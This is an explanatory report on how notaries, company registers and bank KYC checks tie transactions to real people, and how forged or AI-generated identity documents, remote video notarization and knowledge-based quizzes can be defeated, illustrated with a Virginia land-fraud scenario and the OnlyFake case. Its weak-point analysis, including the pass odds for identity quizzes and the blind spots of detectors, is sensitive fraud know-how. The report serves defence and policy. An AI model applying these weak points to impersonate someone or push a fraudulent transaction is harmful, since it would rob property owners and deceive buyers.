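# Identity Verification and Notarization When AI Agents Can Produce the Paperwork

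## What it takes to tie a transaction to a person

Identity verification means establishing that a real, identifiable person is behind a transaction, such as a land sale, a company filing or a new bank account. Notarization is an old, specialised form of it, in which an official certifies that an identified person appeared and signed, acknowledged or swore to a document. Both depend on identity proofing, which establishes that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the applicant. Officials have long done much of this by looking at documents such as passports, deeds and certificates of incorporation.

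They are trying to reach the human principal, the person who answers for the transaction, though others may carry it out on that person's behalf. (US notary law also uses "the principal" for the signer, who may be somebody else.) The human principal may now deal with the official through an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks such as filling in forms, filing and paying. In law, an agent is someone with power to bind another, and an AI agent is not an agent in that sense.

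### Three checks and who relies on them

A notary's certificate lets buyers, lenders, courts and land-record clerks rely on a signature they did not see being made. Each U.S. state makes its own notary rules, and the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts (2018)* is a model statute, with commentary, that states may adopt. It requires a notary who takes an acknowledgment to determine that the person appearing is who they claim to be and that the signature is theirs. The signer's appearance also gives the notary a chance to judge whether the signer is competent and willing. According to the commentary, a notary who has doubts may refuse to proceed, but notaries have no duty to investigate either question.

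A company register lets the public see who runs and who controls a company. Companies House, which keeps the UK register, describes this openness as what a company gives in return for limited liability. Anyone considering doing business with a company can search the register for free, and credit reference agencies and the police can obtain some details that the public cannot see. Directors must verify their identity, and so must each "person with significant control" (PSC). A PSC is roughly the UK register's equivalent of a beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company, regardless of who is listed as its director. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, the registrar must seek to keep the register accurate and to stop its records from giving the public a false or misleading impression. The registrar's role has grown since an older notice, *Follow companies for free*,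 in which Companies House told users that it had neither the legal power nor the capability to verify what companies sent in.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the identification and due diligence that banks and similar firms must carry out on customers. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in passing in *How to Count AIs*, a law article about AI agents, that KYC rules tie financial transactions to identifiable persons, which helps to detect money laundering and fraud. Banks use the results to decide whom to serve, and investigators use them later to trace money. Trading partners tend to rely on them too, with less justification, because a seller's bank account shows only that some bank once accepted the seller's evidence.

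### A vacant plot for sale

Suppose a UK company owns a vacant building plot in Virginia. A local builder receives an email from someone claiming to be the company's director, who offers the plot for cash at slightly below the market price. The builder never meets anyone and receives everything else electronically: an extract from the UK register, a scan of the director's passport, a board resolution approving the sale, a deed with a certificate from a notary who saw the signer by video, and the company's bank details.

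None of this proves fraud, since honest owners who live abroad sell land in much the same way. But it resembles the pattern that Jones, Raymond and colleagues (2025) described to Virginia's legislature in *Deed Fraud Study Final Report*. Impostors there mostly target vacant land and second homes, and prefer properties without a mortgage. The warning signs include a cash sale, a low price, a request to sign and notarize remotely, and urgent messages sent only by email or text. In most sales nobody verifies the seller's identity until closing, when the deed and the money change hands. After that, little prevents a forged deed from being recorded, because Virginia's court clerks must record any document that appears to have the necessary information, signatures and proof of notarization, even if it looks forged.

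It is hard to say how common seller impersonation is. Jones and colleagues cite figures from the American Land Title Association, the trade body for firms that insure buyers against defects in ownership. In 2023, 28% of title insurers saw at least one attempt to impersonate a seller, and in April 2024 alone, 19% did. Fraud and forgery claims accounted for 21% of the money title insurers spent in 2023. These firms sell protection against the fraud they are counting, and the share of insurers that saw an attempt is weak evidence of how many attempts there were or how many succeeded.

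Jones and colleagues argue that the root cause of deed fraud is a failure to verify the seller's identity accurately. That explanation fits an impostor who poses as a private owner, but it seems too narrow for a company, where the sale may be fraudulent even if the director in the email is the person in the passport.

### Five claims that people run together

The builder would like to believe something simple, that the seller is real. That belief contains at least five separate claims:

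1. The document is genuine. It comes from the person or office it names, and nobody has altered it since.
2. The applicant is the living person whom the document describes.
3. That person is present and willing now.
4. That person, and nobody behind them, controls the transaction.
5. Whoever acts has authority to do so.

Any of these can hold while the next one fails. The scan may show a genuine but stolen passport, presented by an impostor. The real director may have verified their identity with Companies House last year and know nothing about this week's sale. Or the director may appear on the notary's screen, match the passport, and sign because someone off camera is threatening them.

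Control is harder to test, because most of the evidence for it isn't available at the signing. A nominee, a real person who lends their name to a company or account that someone else controls, can present a genuine passport, match its photograph and sign willingly. Checks of the documents and the face will correctly confirm who the nominee is, but they won't show that the human principal is someone else.

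Whether someone has authority to sign is a legal question that examining their face or documents can't settle. A director may own the whole company and still need a second director's consent to sell land. Under the uniform law, a person who signs for a company declares to the notary that they have proper authority, and the Uniform Law Commission leaves it to each state's law of agency to determine whether they do. Companies House issues every company a six-character code for online filing, treats it as the equivalent of an officer's signature, and warns that anyone who knows it can change the company's details. Someone with the code can therefore act for the company even if the company never gave them authority.

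The three regimes cover the five claims unevenly. In outline, and leaving out exceptions:

| Claim | US notary | UK company register | Bank KYC check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document is genuine | Examines an identity document, unless the notary knows the signer or a credible witness vouches for them | Part of the identity check on directors and PSCs | Examines identity documents, or compares the customer's details with other sources |
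| The applicant is the living person it describes | Yes, through appearance | Yes, for directors, PSCs and people who file | Yes, when the customer opens the account |
| That person is present and willing now | Presence, yes; on willingness, may refuse if in doubt | Not at each filing | No separate test of willingness |
| That person, and nobody behind them, controls the transaction | No | The company must name its PSCs | Asks company customers about their beneficial owners |
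| Whoever acts has authority | The signer declares it | The company's code stands in for an officer's signature | Records who may operate the account |

The regimes rely much more on what the applicant declares in the rows on control and authority than in the upper rows, where somebody examines evidence. The builder has papers from three institutions and may mistake them for three independent confirmations. The register extract and the bank's file may both rely on the same director's statements about who controls the company. As evidence that the director may sell this particular plot, the builder has a board resolution that the director supplied and a declaration that the director made.

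### False papers and machine-drafted papers

Now suppose that the company is honest, and that its director told an AI agent to draft the resolution, fill in the deed and write the emails. None of the papers is false on that account. A document is false when it does not come from the person or office it names, or when someone has tampered with it: a passport that no passport office issued, say, or a deed with the signature of someone who never signed. (A resolution that the real director signed, about a board meeting that never took place, is a different problem. The document is genuine and the statement in it is a lie.)

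Under the uniform law, a person signs a record by putting their name or another symbol to it with the present intent to authenticate or adopt it, regardless of who wrote the text. They must do this personally unless they are physically unable to sign. The same statute bars notaries public from drafting legal records, so the wording normally comes from another source, perhaps a lawyer or a printed form. An AI agent is one more such source, and by now an ordinary one. The demonstrations accompanying OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, include filling in a Form 1040, the US income tax return, and formatting a legal document.

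So "was this written by AI?" is the wrong test. It would delay an honest director who used AI to help draft a resolution, but accept a forged deed that someone typed by hand or a nominee's genuine passport. The question comes closer to being useful for identity documents, since only the issuer may make a passport and an AI-generated picture of one is therefore false. But it is false because the passport office never issued it, and a passport forged without AI is just as false.

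### Better forgeries and cheaper attempts

AI does help forgers, in two ways that are worth keeping apart because they put pressure on different controls.

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on fake identity documents, finds that people with very little technical expertise can now produce convincing fakes or alter single fields on a document. This weakens any check that relies on a person or program looking at an image, and the survey argues against treating visual inspection alone as strong evidence. Checks made with the issuer are much less affected. If the builder's lawyer could ask the passport office whether it issued that passport to that person, the quality of the scan would hardly matter.

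The other is price. Das and colleagues describe an underground site that sold fake passports and driver's licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 documents. But an attempt also required somebody to find a suitable plot, write to agents and buyers, complete the forms, answer questions, and start again after each refusal.

In late 2026, AI agents can do a good deal of that kind of office work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill out online forms, research online and carry multistep workflows through to polished documents. But agents are not yet dependable employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models scored 65% on average when given the regular work of the research group Epoch AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even the newest models fell short of Epoch's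 standard for its staff.

That shortfall probably matters less to a fraudster than to an employer, because a clumsy application that a clerk rejects costs the fraudster very little. The price is also still falling. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the November model outscored GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost. Cheap attempts would cause trouble even if forgeries got no better, because a check that stops 99% of fakes still lets through about 100 out of 10,000.

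Volume also makes it harder to tell who is acting. Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" for the tie between an AI's actions and a human principal, and they expect people to obscure that tie, some out of malice and others to avoid liability. They write that starting another copy of a model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. The number is surely rhetorical, but the gap is real. An AI agent could send out offers for ten thousand plots in an afternoon, but to complete even one of those sales, someone still has to pass a notary's check of their face and a bank's check of their account.

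## Forged identity documents and their detection

Notaries and banks usually begin with a passport or driver's licence, or with a picture of one when the customer is somewhere else. The builder in Virginia has only a scan of the director's passport. A scan doesn't capture many of a passport's features, which limits what anyone can learn from it.

### What the issuer builds in

Passport makers use materials and printing methods that are hard to buy or imitate. The African Union's passport standard, *Minimum Technical Specifications and Security Features* (2018), requires paper with a two-tone watermark, a controlled response to ultraviolet light, and chemicals that react when someone tries to wash out the ink. The background must combine microprint with guilloche, a pattern of fine interlaced lines, and with "rainbow" printing, in which one colour shades gradually into the next. Some inks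 must glow under ultraviolet light, and some must change colour with the viewing angle. The printing methods for fixed text include intaglio, which leaves ridges of ink that a fingertip can feel.

Other issuers use polycarbonate, a hard plastic, and engrave the holder's portrait into it with a laser. Vinogradov (2026) explains in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that each printing method leaves its own fine texture. The wrong process can therefore reveal a forgery even when the design is exactly right. A public glossary from the Council of the European Union lists many more features, including weak points that make part of a document tear when someone tampers with it.

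A forged passport must also match the layout of genuine passports of its type, with the same fields in the same places and typefaces, and its details must agree with one another. The machine-readable zone, the lines of capitals, digits and chevrons at the foot of the photo page, repeats the main details and adds check digits calculated from the other characters. The formula is public because border systems everywhere need it, so a forger can calculate them too. Wrong check digits therefore expose careless forgeries, but correct ones are very weak evidence that a passport is genuine.

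| Feature | With the document in hand | In a single photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Paper or plastic | Feel, stiffness, watermark against the light | Surface appearance only |
| Printing method | Raised ink or engraving, visible under a lens | Some texture, if the image is sharp |
| Ultraviolet ink | Glows under a lamp | Nothing |
| Colour-shifting ink and holograms | Change as the document tilts | One frozen view |
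| Microprint | Readable under a lens | Usually a blurred line |
| Layout and typefaces | Visible | Visible |
| Machine-readable zone | Readable | Readable |

The security features that show most clearly in a photograph of an identity document are the ones a forger can copy from someone else's photograph. The IACC, a trade group that campaigns against counterfeiting, defines microprint as print too small for a photocopier or scanner to reproduce. Das and colleagues say a high-resolution flatbed scanner can preserve it. But a phone camera, which is what most applicants have, adds blur, glare, distortion and compression.

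Other checks can recover some of the evidence lost in a photo of a document. A short video of the document being tilted shows whether its hologram changes as it should, and Vinogradov notes that the Monetary Authority of Singapore recommends that financial institutions check such features. If a passport has a chip, reading it avoids relying on a picture. A notary who meets the signer can handle the document, as the National Notary Association's *fake AI passports put Notaries on alert* advised in May 2025, and feel for peeling laminate or a raised patch where someone has pasted in a photo.

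### Where a forgery enters the check

In a remote check, the applicant photographs the document. The app or website straightens, resizes and compresses the image and sends it on. Software reads the text, compares the layout with the expected template, looks for signs of tampering and produces a score. A rule turns the score into a decision or passes doubtful cases to a person. The system then stores the result and reports it to the bank.

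In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a fake document to a genuine camera. The image tends to contain physical traces of the fakery, such as a printer's dot pattern or the ripples (moiré) that appear when someone photographs a screen. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds fabricated images or video into the system after the camera or in place of it. This requires no physical forgery, so software that looks for printer dots or screen ripples has none to detect.

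Das and colleagues also identify later points in the process where an intruder could change the score, the stored record or the answer sent back to the bank. These attacks involve breaking into a computer system, and a better forgery doesn't help with them. Problems can also arise before the check. If a passport office issues a real passport to the wrong person, every later examination will correctly find it genuine. Das and colleagues regard a compromise at the issuing stage as rare but potentially systemic.

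The distinction matters less where a site lets applicants upload a file, because a forger has no camera to bypass and can submit a fabricated image the same way an honest customer submits a scan.

The evidence on injected images is discouraging. Das and colleagues describe a 2025 competition in which 26 teams tried to detect altered identity documents, partly on a private set of about 20,000 real documents. Standard forgery detectors had average error rates of 24% to 31% on altered text and 37% to 58% on swapped portraits, compared with 50% for guessing. Purpose-built systems did better, but none could reliably locate the most careful alterations to small text fields, which hold dates and document numbers.

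### How often software accepts a forgery

Two error rates describe a detector. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks it accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine documents it rejects. Most detectors give each image a score, and the operator sets the threshold for acceptance. A stricter threshold lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER, so either rate means little without the other.

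For their July 2026 survey, Das and colleagues found 1,668 records in the research literature and kept the 53 publications that focused on forged identity documents. Their main criticism of this work is that researchers train and test their detectors on mock-ups, because privacy law makes it hard to publish pictures of real passports. They call this problem the "Reality Gap". Only one of the nine public datasets or dataset families they list contains material from real documents, and it consists of anonymised fragments from 30 people's Spanish identity documents. None of the nine covers printed forgeries, digital alterations and wholly AI-generated documents together.

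A detector can do very well under these conditions without learning much about real forgeries. One detector made no errors on a public set of laminated mock-ups, but two competitions that tested detectors on unfamiliar data reported equal error rates (the error rate at the threshold where APCER and BPCER are equal) of about 22% and 11%. Entrants that trained on companies' large private collections clearly beat those that trained on public data.

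Das and colleagues then ran their own test of nine publicly available models. They made 140 forged cards with the help of generative AI, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices, which gave 560 attack images. They added 136 images of genuine documents. The test was "zero-shot", meaning that no model had been given the test images or the forged templates beforehand. Four of the models were general-purpose AI models, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they queried on 1 June 2026. The other five were image models that researchers had trained to spot forged documents.

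With the threshold at its default of 0.5, the APCER ran from 24.29% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 37.14% for the two GPT-5 models. The survey's abstract is imprecise in putting this above 25% for even the strongest models "under security-oriented operating conditions", because the best result was slightly under 25% and the default threshold is not especially secure. At a more secure setting, with the APCER held at 1%, Das and colleagues found that every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents, and two rejected all of them.

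The test is small. It includes only 136 genuine images, and as Das and colleagues point out, four photographs of one card are not four independent forgeries. The published scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini on the attack images agree to three decimal places, which would be strange for two different models and may be an error in the table. OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 models. All the attacks were printed cards held in front of a camera, so the test doesn't cover injection, which should be harder to detect.

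More importantly, none of the nine is a product that banks buy. Commercial detectors are probably better, given how much private training data helped in the competitions, but outsiders can't check by how much. The survey's one hint about systems in use comes from researchers who applied a new method to 20,448 Canadian identity documents and found 276 physical forgeries, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. That 80% can't be read as the detectors' overall miss rate, because the 276 exclude any forgery that only the existing detectors caught. Still, the result suggests that a whole family of forgeries can go unnoticed for some time.

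### What an expert sees

Vinogradov's conclusion seems to be the opposite. He asked a range of publicly available image models, both open-source and commercial, to produce whole documents, set an existing design in a realistic scene, replace portraits and add text. He then examined the results as a document examiner would.

The documents that the models generated from scratch were poor. They had garbled lettering and looked too clean, and prompts for a California licence repeatedly produced images of bears. Edits to an existing document were more convincing at a glance, but a portrait meant to look laser-engraved resembled a greyscale digital photo, and the simulated inkjet grain was too regular. The models also damaged parts of the document they had not been asked to change, smoothing away background patterns and turning microprint into nonsense. Vinogradov concludes that such models, used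 without modification, pose a limited threat to any check that examines material and texture, and that people may be overestimating the risk of forgeries that could pass forensic examination.

Vinogradov presents his study as qualitative, with illustrative examples. It contains no error rates and involves no deployed checking system. Some of the faults he found also look temporary. In 200 attempts to insert text into identity documents, Das and colleagues found that AI models reproduced the script properly in 98% of English fields, against 12% of Chinese and 6% of Bengali ones. A checker could treat badly rendered Bengali script as a warning sign today, but the English figure shows how quickly such clues can disappear. The wrong texture may remain a clue for longer, though Vinogradov doesn't consider it a fundamental barrier to a determined forger.

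The two studies mostly don't conflict, because they involved different examiners and different evidence. Vinogradov's expert had images clear enough to show engraving and microprint, while the software in the survey's test had photographs of plastic cards and relied on cues learned in training. The same forgery could easily fail the expert's inspection and pass the software's. Vinogradov makes much the same point when he warns that blur, compression and poor light hide the cues an examiner needs, and that some platforms seem to check little beyond general appearance.

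Das and colleagues rate the impact of fully AI-generated documents as critical, while Vinogradov thinks public alarm has run ahead of what the models can do. The forged cards in the survey's test combined existing layouts with AI-made faces and text, so the test doesn't show that a model can invent a convincing passport from scratch, and it doesn't refute Vinogradov's narrower claim. But that claim offers little reassurance to a bank that accepts phone pictures, because the bank isn't carrying out the kind of inspection he has in mind.

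### OnlyFake

Yurii Nazarenko, a Ukrainian national, ran OnlyFake, the underground site with the $15 passports, from about 2021 to 2024. He pleaded guilty in New York on 26 February 2026 to conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, the site sold pictures of driver's licences for all fifty US states and of passports for the United States and about 56 other countries. Customers could have the document look like a scan or a snapshot of a card lying on a table, and they could buy up to 1,000 at a time. Prosecutors noted that many financial institutions accept scans or photographs from new customers, so OnlyFake needed to supply only pictures.

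The charge carried a maximum of 15 years in prison. At the sentencing in late June, the judge considered the year Nazarenko had already spent in jail to be enough, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. The court also ordered his removal to Ukraine and dropped the six remaining counts at the prosecutors' request, according to *Украинский мошенник попросил суд в США выслать его в Молдавию или Румынию* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that cites the court file.

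It is unclear how many forgeries OnlyFake sold. Prosecutors said that customers had used the site to generate "at least approximately" 10,000 documents, and Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as its proceeds. The prosecutors' announcement gives no unit price. *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs*, a February 2024 investigation by 404 Media, is the source of the $15 figure. At that price, 10,000 documents would have brought in $150,000, and it would take 80,000 to reach $1.2 million. Perhaps the site sold many more than 10,000, or charged more for some of them, or the cryptocurrency it took in payment rose in value.

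In at least one documented case, 404 Media used a fake from the site OnlyFake to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Undercover FBI agents later bought five documents from the site, according to a summary of the indictment in *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs*, a post on the fraud blog Frank on Fraud. The purchases show that the site delivered what it advertised, but they don't show how often its documents worked, and nobody has published a success rate.

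How much OnlyFake relied on AI is also unclear. The site advertised "neural networks", and press accounts have generally repeated the claim. RIA Novosti also attributes it to US investigators, but prosecutors didn't mention AI when they announced the plea. Vinogradov thinks it plausible that the site mainly filled in ready-made templates and used AI for a few jobs such as portraits and signatures. He points to a similar service, VerifTools, whose images contained traces of ordinary editing software.

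Selling images of fake documents doesn't require AI. The U.S. Department of Justice has charged two men over SecondEye, an operation in Karachi that, according to the indictment, had been selling digital images of false documents for opening online accounts since at least 2011. So OnlyFake is good evidence that a picture of a document can get a stranger through an identity check and that people will sell such pictures cheaply and in bulk, but it is much weaker evidence of what generative AI has added.

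### The chatbot passport

In April 2025 Borys Musielak, a Polish engineer and investor, posted a picture of a replica of his own passport, which he had made with ChatGPT in five minutes. *Expert used ChatGPT-4o to create a replica of his passport* (Paganini, 2025) quotes his post, which claimed only that most automated KYC systems "would likely accept" the replica. The article's own headline went further, describing the replica as "bypassing KYC", and the *Times of India* reported that it had passed checks at the payment company Revolut and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

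Musielak told L33tz, in *AI-Passport Scares Are Pushing For Digital IDs*, that he had never tried the passport on any KYC system, that the newspaper had made up the claim that it passed, and that he was sure it would fail a proper check. He also has a stake in the argument, because he invests in a company that sells electronic identity, and his post presented digitally verified identity as the only way forward.

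The demonstration showed that, for at least a few days, an ordinary chatbot would produce a plausible picture of a passport for anyone who asked. Biometric Update's *Social buzzes with ChatGPT-generated passports and ID cards* reported that ChatGPT soon began to refuse such requests, and that some later images carried labels such as "sample". The National Notary Association alerted its members to the story but said it knew of no attempt to show a notary an AI-made document.

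Most figures on how common AI-made documents are come from companies that sell protection against them. *AI Fake IDs and the New KYC Risk* (2026), by the identity-check vendor Sumsub, reports that generative AI tools produced 2% of the fake documents the company detected over six months of 2025. The article opens by saying that AI-made IDs are "already breaking" traditional KYC, even though 98% of the detected fakes were made by other methods. The AI-made share of all fakes could be higher, since the best AI forgeries may be among those Sumsub misses. Still, a bank that guarded only against AI-made documents would have been looking for a small part of the forgeries Sumsub found.

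### Most rejected documents are genuine

Even a fairly good detector produces awkward results when forgeries are rare. Suppose that 100,000 people apply for accounts and 1,000 of them use forged documents. The detector misses 25% of the forgeries, close to the best result in the survey's test at the default threshold, and rejects 5% of genuine documents. (The 5% is purely illustrative.)

It catches 750 forgeries and lets 250 through. It also rejects 4,950 of the 99,000 honest applicants. That makes 5,700 rejections, of which only about 13% are forgeries. Measured error rates from the survey's test, applied to the same 100,000 people, give results that are no better:

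| Detector and setting | Forgeries accepted | Genuine documents rejected | Forgeries as a share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative (25% missed, 5% wrongly rejected) | 250 | 4,950 | 13% |
| GPT-5, default threshold | 371 | 5,821 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, default threshold | 243 | 17,474 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, APCER held at 1% | 10 | 72,310 | 1% |

The last row describes a bank that has nearly solved its forgery problem by turning away almost three-quarters of its honest customers.

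The 13% depends heavily on how common forgery is. If 10,000 of the 100,000 applicants were forgers, the illustrative detector would reject 12,000 applicants, and 7,500 of those rejections, or 63%, would be correct. The same software can therefore seem excellent on a channel that fraudsters favour and useless at an ordinary branch. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because the detector in the first example judges 94.8% of applicants correctly, while one that accepted everybody would score 99%.

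Banks can't refuse all 5,700 people, most of whom will be honest, so someone has to take a second look. How well this works depends on the evidence the reviewer has. Vinogradov argues that when an image is poor enough, neither people nor software can reach a reliable conclusion about the document in it. A reviewer who asks for a sharper picture or a video of the document being tilted, or who can check the details with the issuer, has a real chance of telling the 750 forgeries from the 4,950 genuine documents. The reviewer never sees the 250 forgeries that the software accepted.

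## Appearing before a notary, in person and online

The deed is the only one of the builder's papers that includes an official's statement that somebody saw the signer. Buyers tend to read more into that statement than the notary certified, which is rather little. How far the builder can trust even that depends on how the notary identified the person on the screen.

### What the notary certifies

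Deeds normally carry an acknowledgment, which is one of several kinds of notarization, or notarial act. Under the *Virginia Notary Act*, a person making an acknowledgment appears before the notary with the document. The notary must know the person or identify them through "satisfactory evidence of identity". The person then indicates that they signed voluntarily and for the purposes stated in the document.

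The notary checks that the signer appears and confirms their identity, but relies mostly on the signer's word that they are willing to sign and, if they are signing for a company, that they have the authority to do so. The notary doesn't have to watch anyone sign. The Uniform Law Commission notes in its commentary that signing in front of the notary is common practice, but that signers may instead declare that a signature already on the document is theirs.

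A notary doesn't certify that a document is true. If someone swears to a statement, the notary certifies that the signer swore to it, and the signer is responsible for any lie. The certificate doesn't confirm ownership either. Someone could draw up a deed to the Virginia plot in their own name, show a notary their genuine driver's licence and acknowledge their signature. The certificate would be correct even if they had never owned the land.

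If asked, Virginia notaries can also check a fact against public records. This is a separate act called "verification of fact" and is not part of an ordinary acknowledgment. The Office of the Secretary of the Commonwealth's *A Handbook for Virginia Notaries Public* (2024) gives a company's status as an example of what notaries may confirm this way.

Under the uniform law, a notary's signature and title on a certificate are prima facie evidence (evidence that stands unless someone rebuts it) that the signature is genuine and that the notary holds the office. This probably also helps a good forger, since the real owner has to produce evidence against a certificate that looks valid.

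An AI agent can't make an acknowledgment because the uniform law requires an "individual", by which its drafters mean only humans. The director's AI agent could fill in the deed and book the appointment, but a human being would still have to appear and confirm that the signature is theirs. A fraudster with an AI agent would likewise need an impostor or a way around the requirement.

### When video counts as appearing

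In remote online notarization (RON), the notary and the signer meet over live audio and video and sign electronically, and the session is recorded. Virginia and Montana were the first states to allow this, according to the National Notary Association's *Model Notary Act of 2022* (2022).

The Uniform Law Commission was slower to accept video. Its original commentary on personal appearance rejected even live video, because a notary could not use it to identify the signer properly or judge whether they were competent and willing. In 2018 the Commission amended its model act to allow video, reasoning that technology and commercial identification services now made both possible. The 2018 text still includes the old comment, although a note a dozen pages earlier explains why it no longer applies.

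The later version, in the Uniform Law Commission's *Amendments to Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts* (2021), works as follows:

1. Before their first remote act, the notary tells the state agency that commissions notaries which technology they intend to use.
2. The notary and the signer see and hear each other at the same time.
3. The notary identifies the signer from personal knowledge, from the oath of a credible witness, or by at least two different types of identity proofing. (The model act uses "identity proofing" narrowly, for a service in which a third party compares the signer's information with public or private data.)
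4. The notary confirms that the document on their screen is the one the signer signed. The commentary suggests a secure electronic signature tied to a tamper-evident file, in which any later change will show.
5. The notary, or someone acting for them, records the session. They must keep the recording for ten years unless the state sets another period.
6. The certificate discloses that the notary used communication technology.

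States can also allow online notarization of paper documents signed in ink. The signer signs the document on camera, then sends it to the notary, normally within three days, with a signed declaration under penalty of perjury that it is the same document. The notary then has the recording and the declaration as protection against someone swapping the document in the mail.

A signer may be abroad if the matter has a connection with the United States, such as land there, and the country they are in doesn't prohibit the act. So a director in Britain signing a deed to Virginia land by video isn't odd in itself.

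The Commission left some important choices to the states. It made the notary's journal, a running record of notarial acts, optional because some people consider it too burdensome. It also did not require either of the two identity checks to examine an identity document, since that would have tied the law to a particular technology. States have adapted the model to their own systems. Washington's legislature, for example, enacted the 2018 amendments and let notaries with a separate commission for electronic records notarize remotely.

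By June 2024, 47 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on remote notarial acts, according to the National Notary Association's *Digitally Disguised*, a position paper on deepfakes. That count includes California, where the rules for identifying remote signers don't take effect until 2030.

There is still no federal standard for remote notarization. The U.S. Congress' *Securing and Enabling Commerce Using Remote and Electronic Notarization Act of 2025* (2025), known as the SECURE Notarization Act, would authorize remote notarization in interstate commerce and require broad recognition across state lines. House members introduced the bill in March 2025, and the Senate version followed in May. At the end of August 2026, PolicyRisk's bill tracking page, *SECURE Notarization Act of 2025*, still listed the Senate version as "Introduced", the first stage. If Congress doesn't pass the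 bill before the session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### One document on paper, two checks online

Virginia sets different tests for the two kinds of appearance:

| | Paper notary, signer in the room | Online notary, signer on video |
|---|---|---|
| Personal knowledge | Enough | Enough |
| Credible witness | One whom the notary knows, or two who show identity documents | One whom the notary knows or identifies by two of the methods below |
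| Other evidence | One unexpired photo identity document from the state's list | Two of five: credential analysis, earlier in-person proofing, a digital certificate, knowledge-based authentication (KBA), or another method under state standards |
| Record | Journal, since 1 July 2026 | Journal and a recording of the session |

Online and in-person notaries rely on different kinds of check, so two checks online are not necessarily stricter than one in person. An in-person notary can hold the licence, tilt it and look at the person across the desk. An online notary receives the result of a credential analysis, which Virginia defines as a service that confirms a government identity document by reviewing public or proprietary data sources. Such a service should catch an invented licence number, but it may well accept a forged licence that copies the real owner's name, date of birth and number,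 unless it also has the owner's photograph or finds a flaw in the image.

Earlier in-person proofing relies on a past identity check by a third party, such as a bank or an employer. Jones and colleagues point out that an impostor may have fooled that third party too, or may now be posing as a person who passed. A digital certificate, which the signer unlocks with biometric data or a government-standard card, is much harder for an impostor to use, but few ordinary sellers are likely to have one.

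The witness route has a different weakness, because the notary can check who the witness is but has little evidence of the witness's honesty besides an oath. Virginia requires a credible witness to be honest, reliable and impartial, and to have no stake in the transaction, but an accomplice with genuine papers could still vouch for an impostor. Virginia's advisory group on deed fraud suggested accepting only US citizens as witnesses, because some countries have no extradition agreement with the United States. That would make lying witnesses easier to punish but wouldn't help notaries detect them.

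According to the National Notary Association, the most common pair of checks nationally is credential analysis and a quiz known as knowledge-based authentication (KBA).

### How the quiz works, and who can pass it

Knowledge-based authentication is a timed quiz on personal facts drawn from credit files and public records, such as a past address or the size of a mortgage payment. Under the minimum standard in Virginia's statute, the quiz must have at least five questions with at least five possible answers each. The signer has two minutes and must get 80% of the answers right, or four out of five. Anyone who fails may take up to two more quizzes within 48 hours, and those may reuse up to 60% of the original questions.

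These rules keep out people who know nothing about the owner, but they make passing much easier for anyone who knows a little. The table assumes the minimum quiz and a person who is certain of the same number of answers each time and guesses the rest at random.

| Answers known, out of five | Chance of passing one quiz | Chance of passing within three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 2% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 8% |
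| 2 | 10% | 28% |
| 3 | 36% | 74% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Someone who knows three of the answers needs to guess only one of the other two correctly. The figures for three quizzes are probably too low for a determined impostor, who can look up answers between attempts in case the same questions come up again.

The answers are not hard to get. Jones and colleagues call this the inherent vulnerability of KBA, because criminals have been stealing and selling this sort of data for decades. They cite breaches at the credit bureau Equifax and at data brokers, and note that social media posts reveal some of the remaining information. People can't change a former address the way they can change a stolen password, so a file stolen years ago can still contain correct answers. The time limit, meant to prevent people from looking up answers, does little to stop someone who already has the file open, and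 even less if software is reading it.

Relatives may not need stolen data. The National Notary Association says that many frauds with notarized documents involve close family, and that a spouse or sibling sitting off camera could try to supply the answers.

The same position paper nonetheless calls credential analysis and KBA "formidable obstacles" and suggests that an impostor would need intimate knowledge of the victim's entire life history. That is an exaggeration for a five-question multiple-choice quiz. Views of KBA also differ within Virginia's own study. Its notes of the advisory group's discussions record strong support for online notarization with KBA, while its research appendix lists KBA among the weak points.

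A second check helps less than it seems to, because the two checks can fail together. A breached file with the owner's date of birth, licence number and old addresses helps an impostor both forge the licence and pass the quiz. An honest signer from abroad, such as the British director, may have no US credit history to base quiz questions on, so the builder could reasonably ask which two checks the notary used.

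Virginia's statutory list has included KBA only since 1 July 2024, according to *Virginia Apostille Notary Source Notes*, from the independent site NotaryGeek. The state's handbook, revised that day, described KBA as already in common use among Virginia's notaries.

### Three ways a false deed gets its certificate

An impostor can appear before a careful notary and deceive them with a forged or stolen document, or with the answers to an identity quiz. Better identity checks and training are meant to prevent this, but Virginia has not required training. When Jones and colleagues reported in November 2025, an adult who could read and write English, lived legally in the United States, lived or worked in Virginia and had no disqualifying felony could become a notary for $55 in fees, with no course or exam. Becoming an online notary required another $45 and an electronic seal, but still no training.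 Jones and colleagues count Virginia among 32 states without such requirements, though their source for the number dates from 2015.

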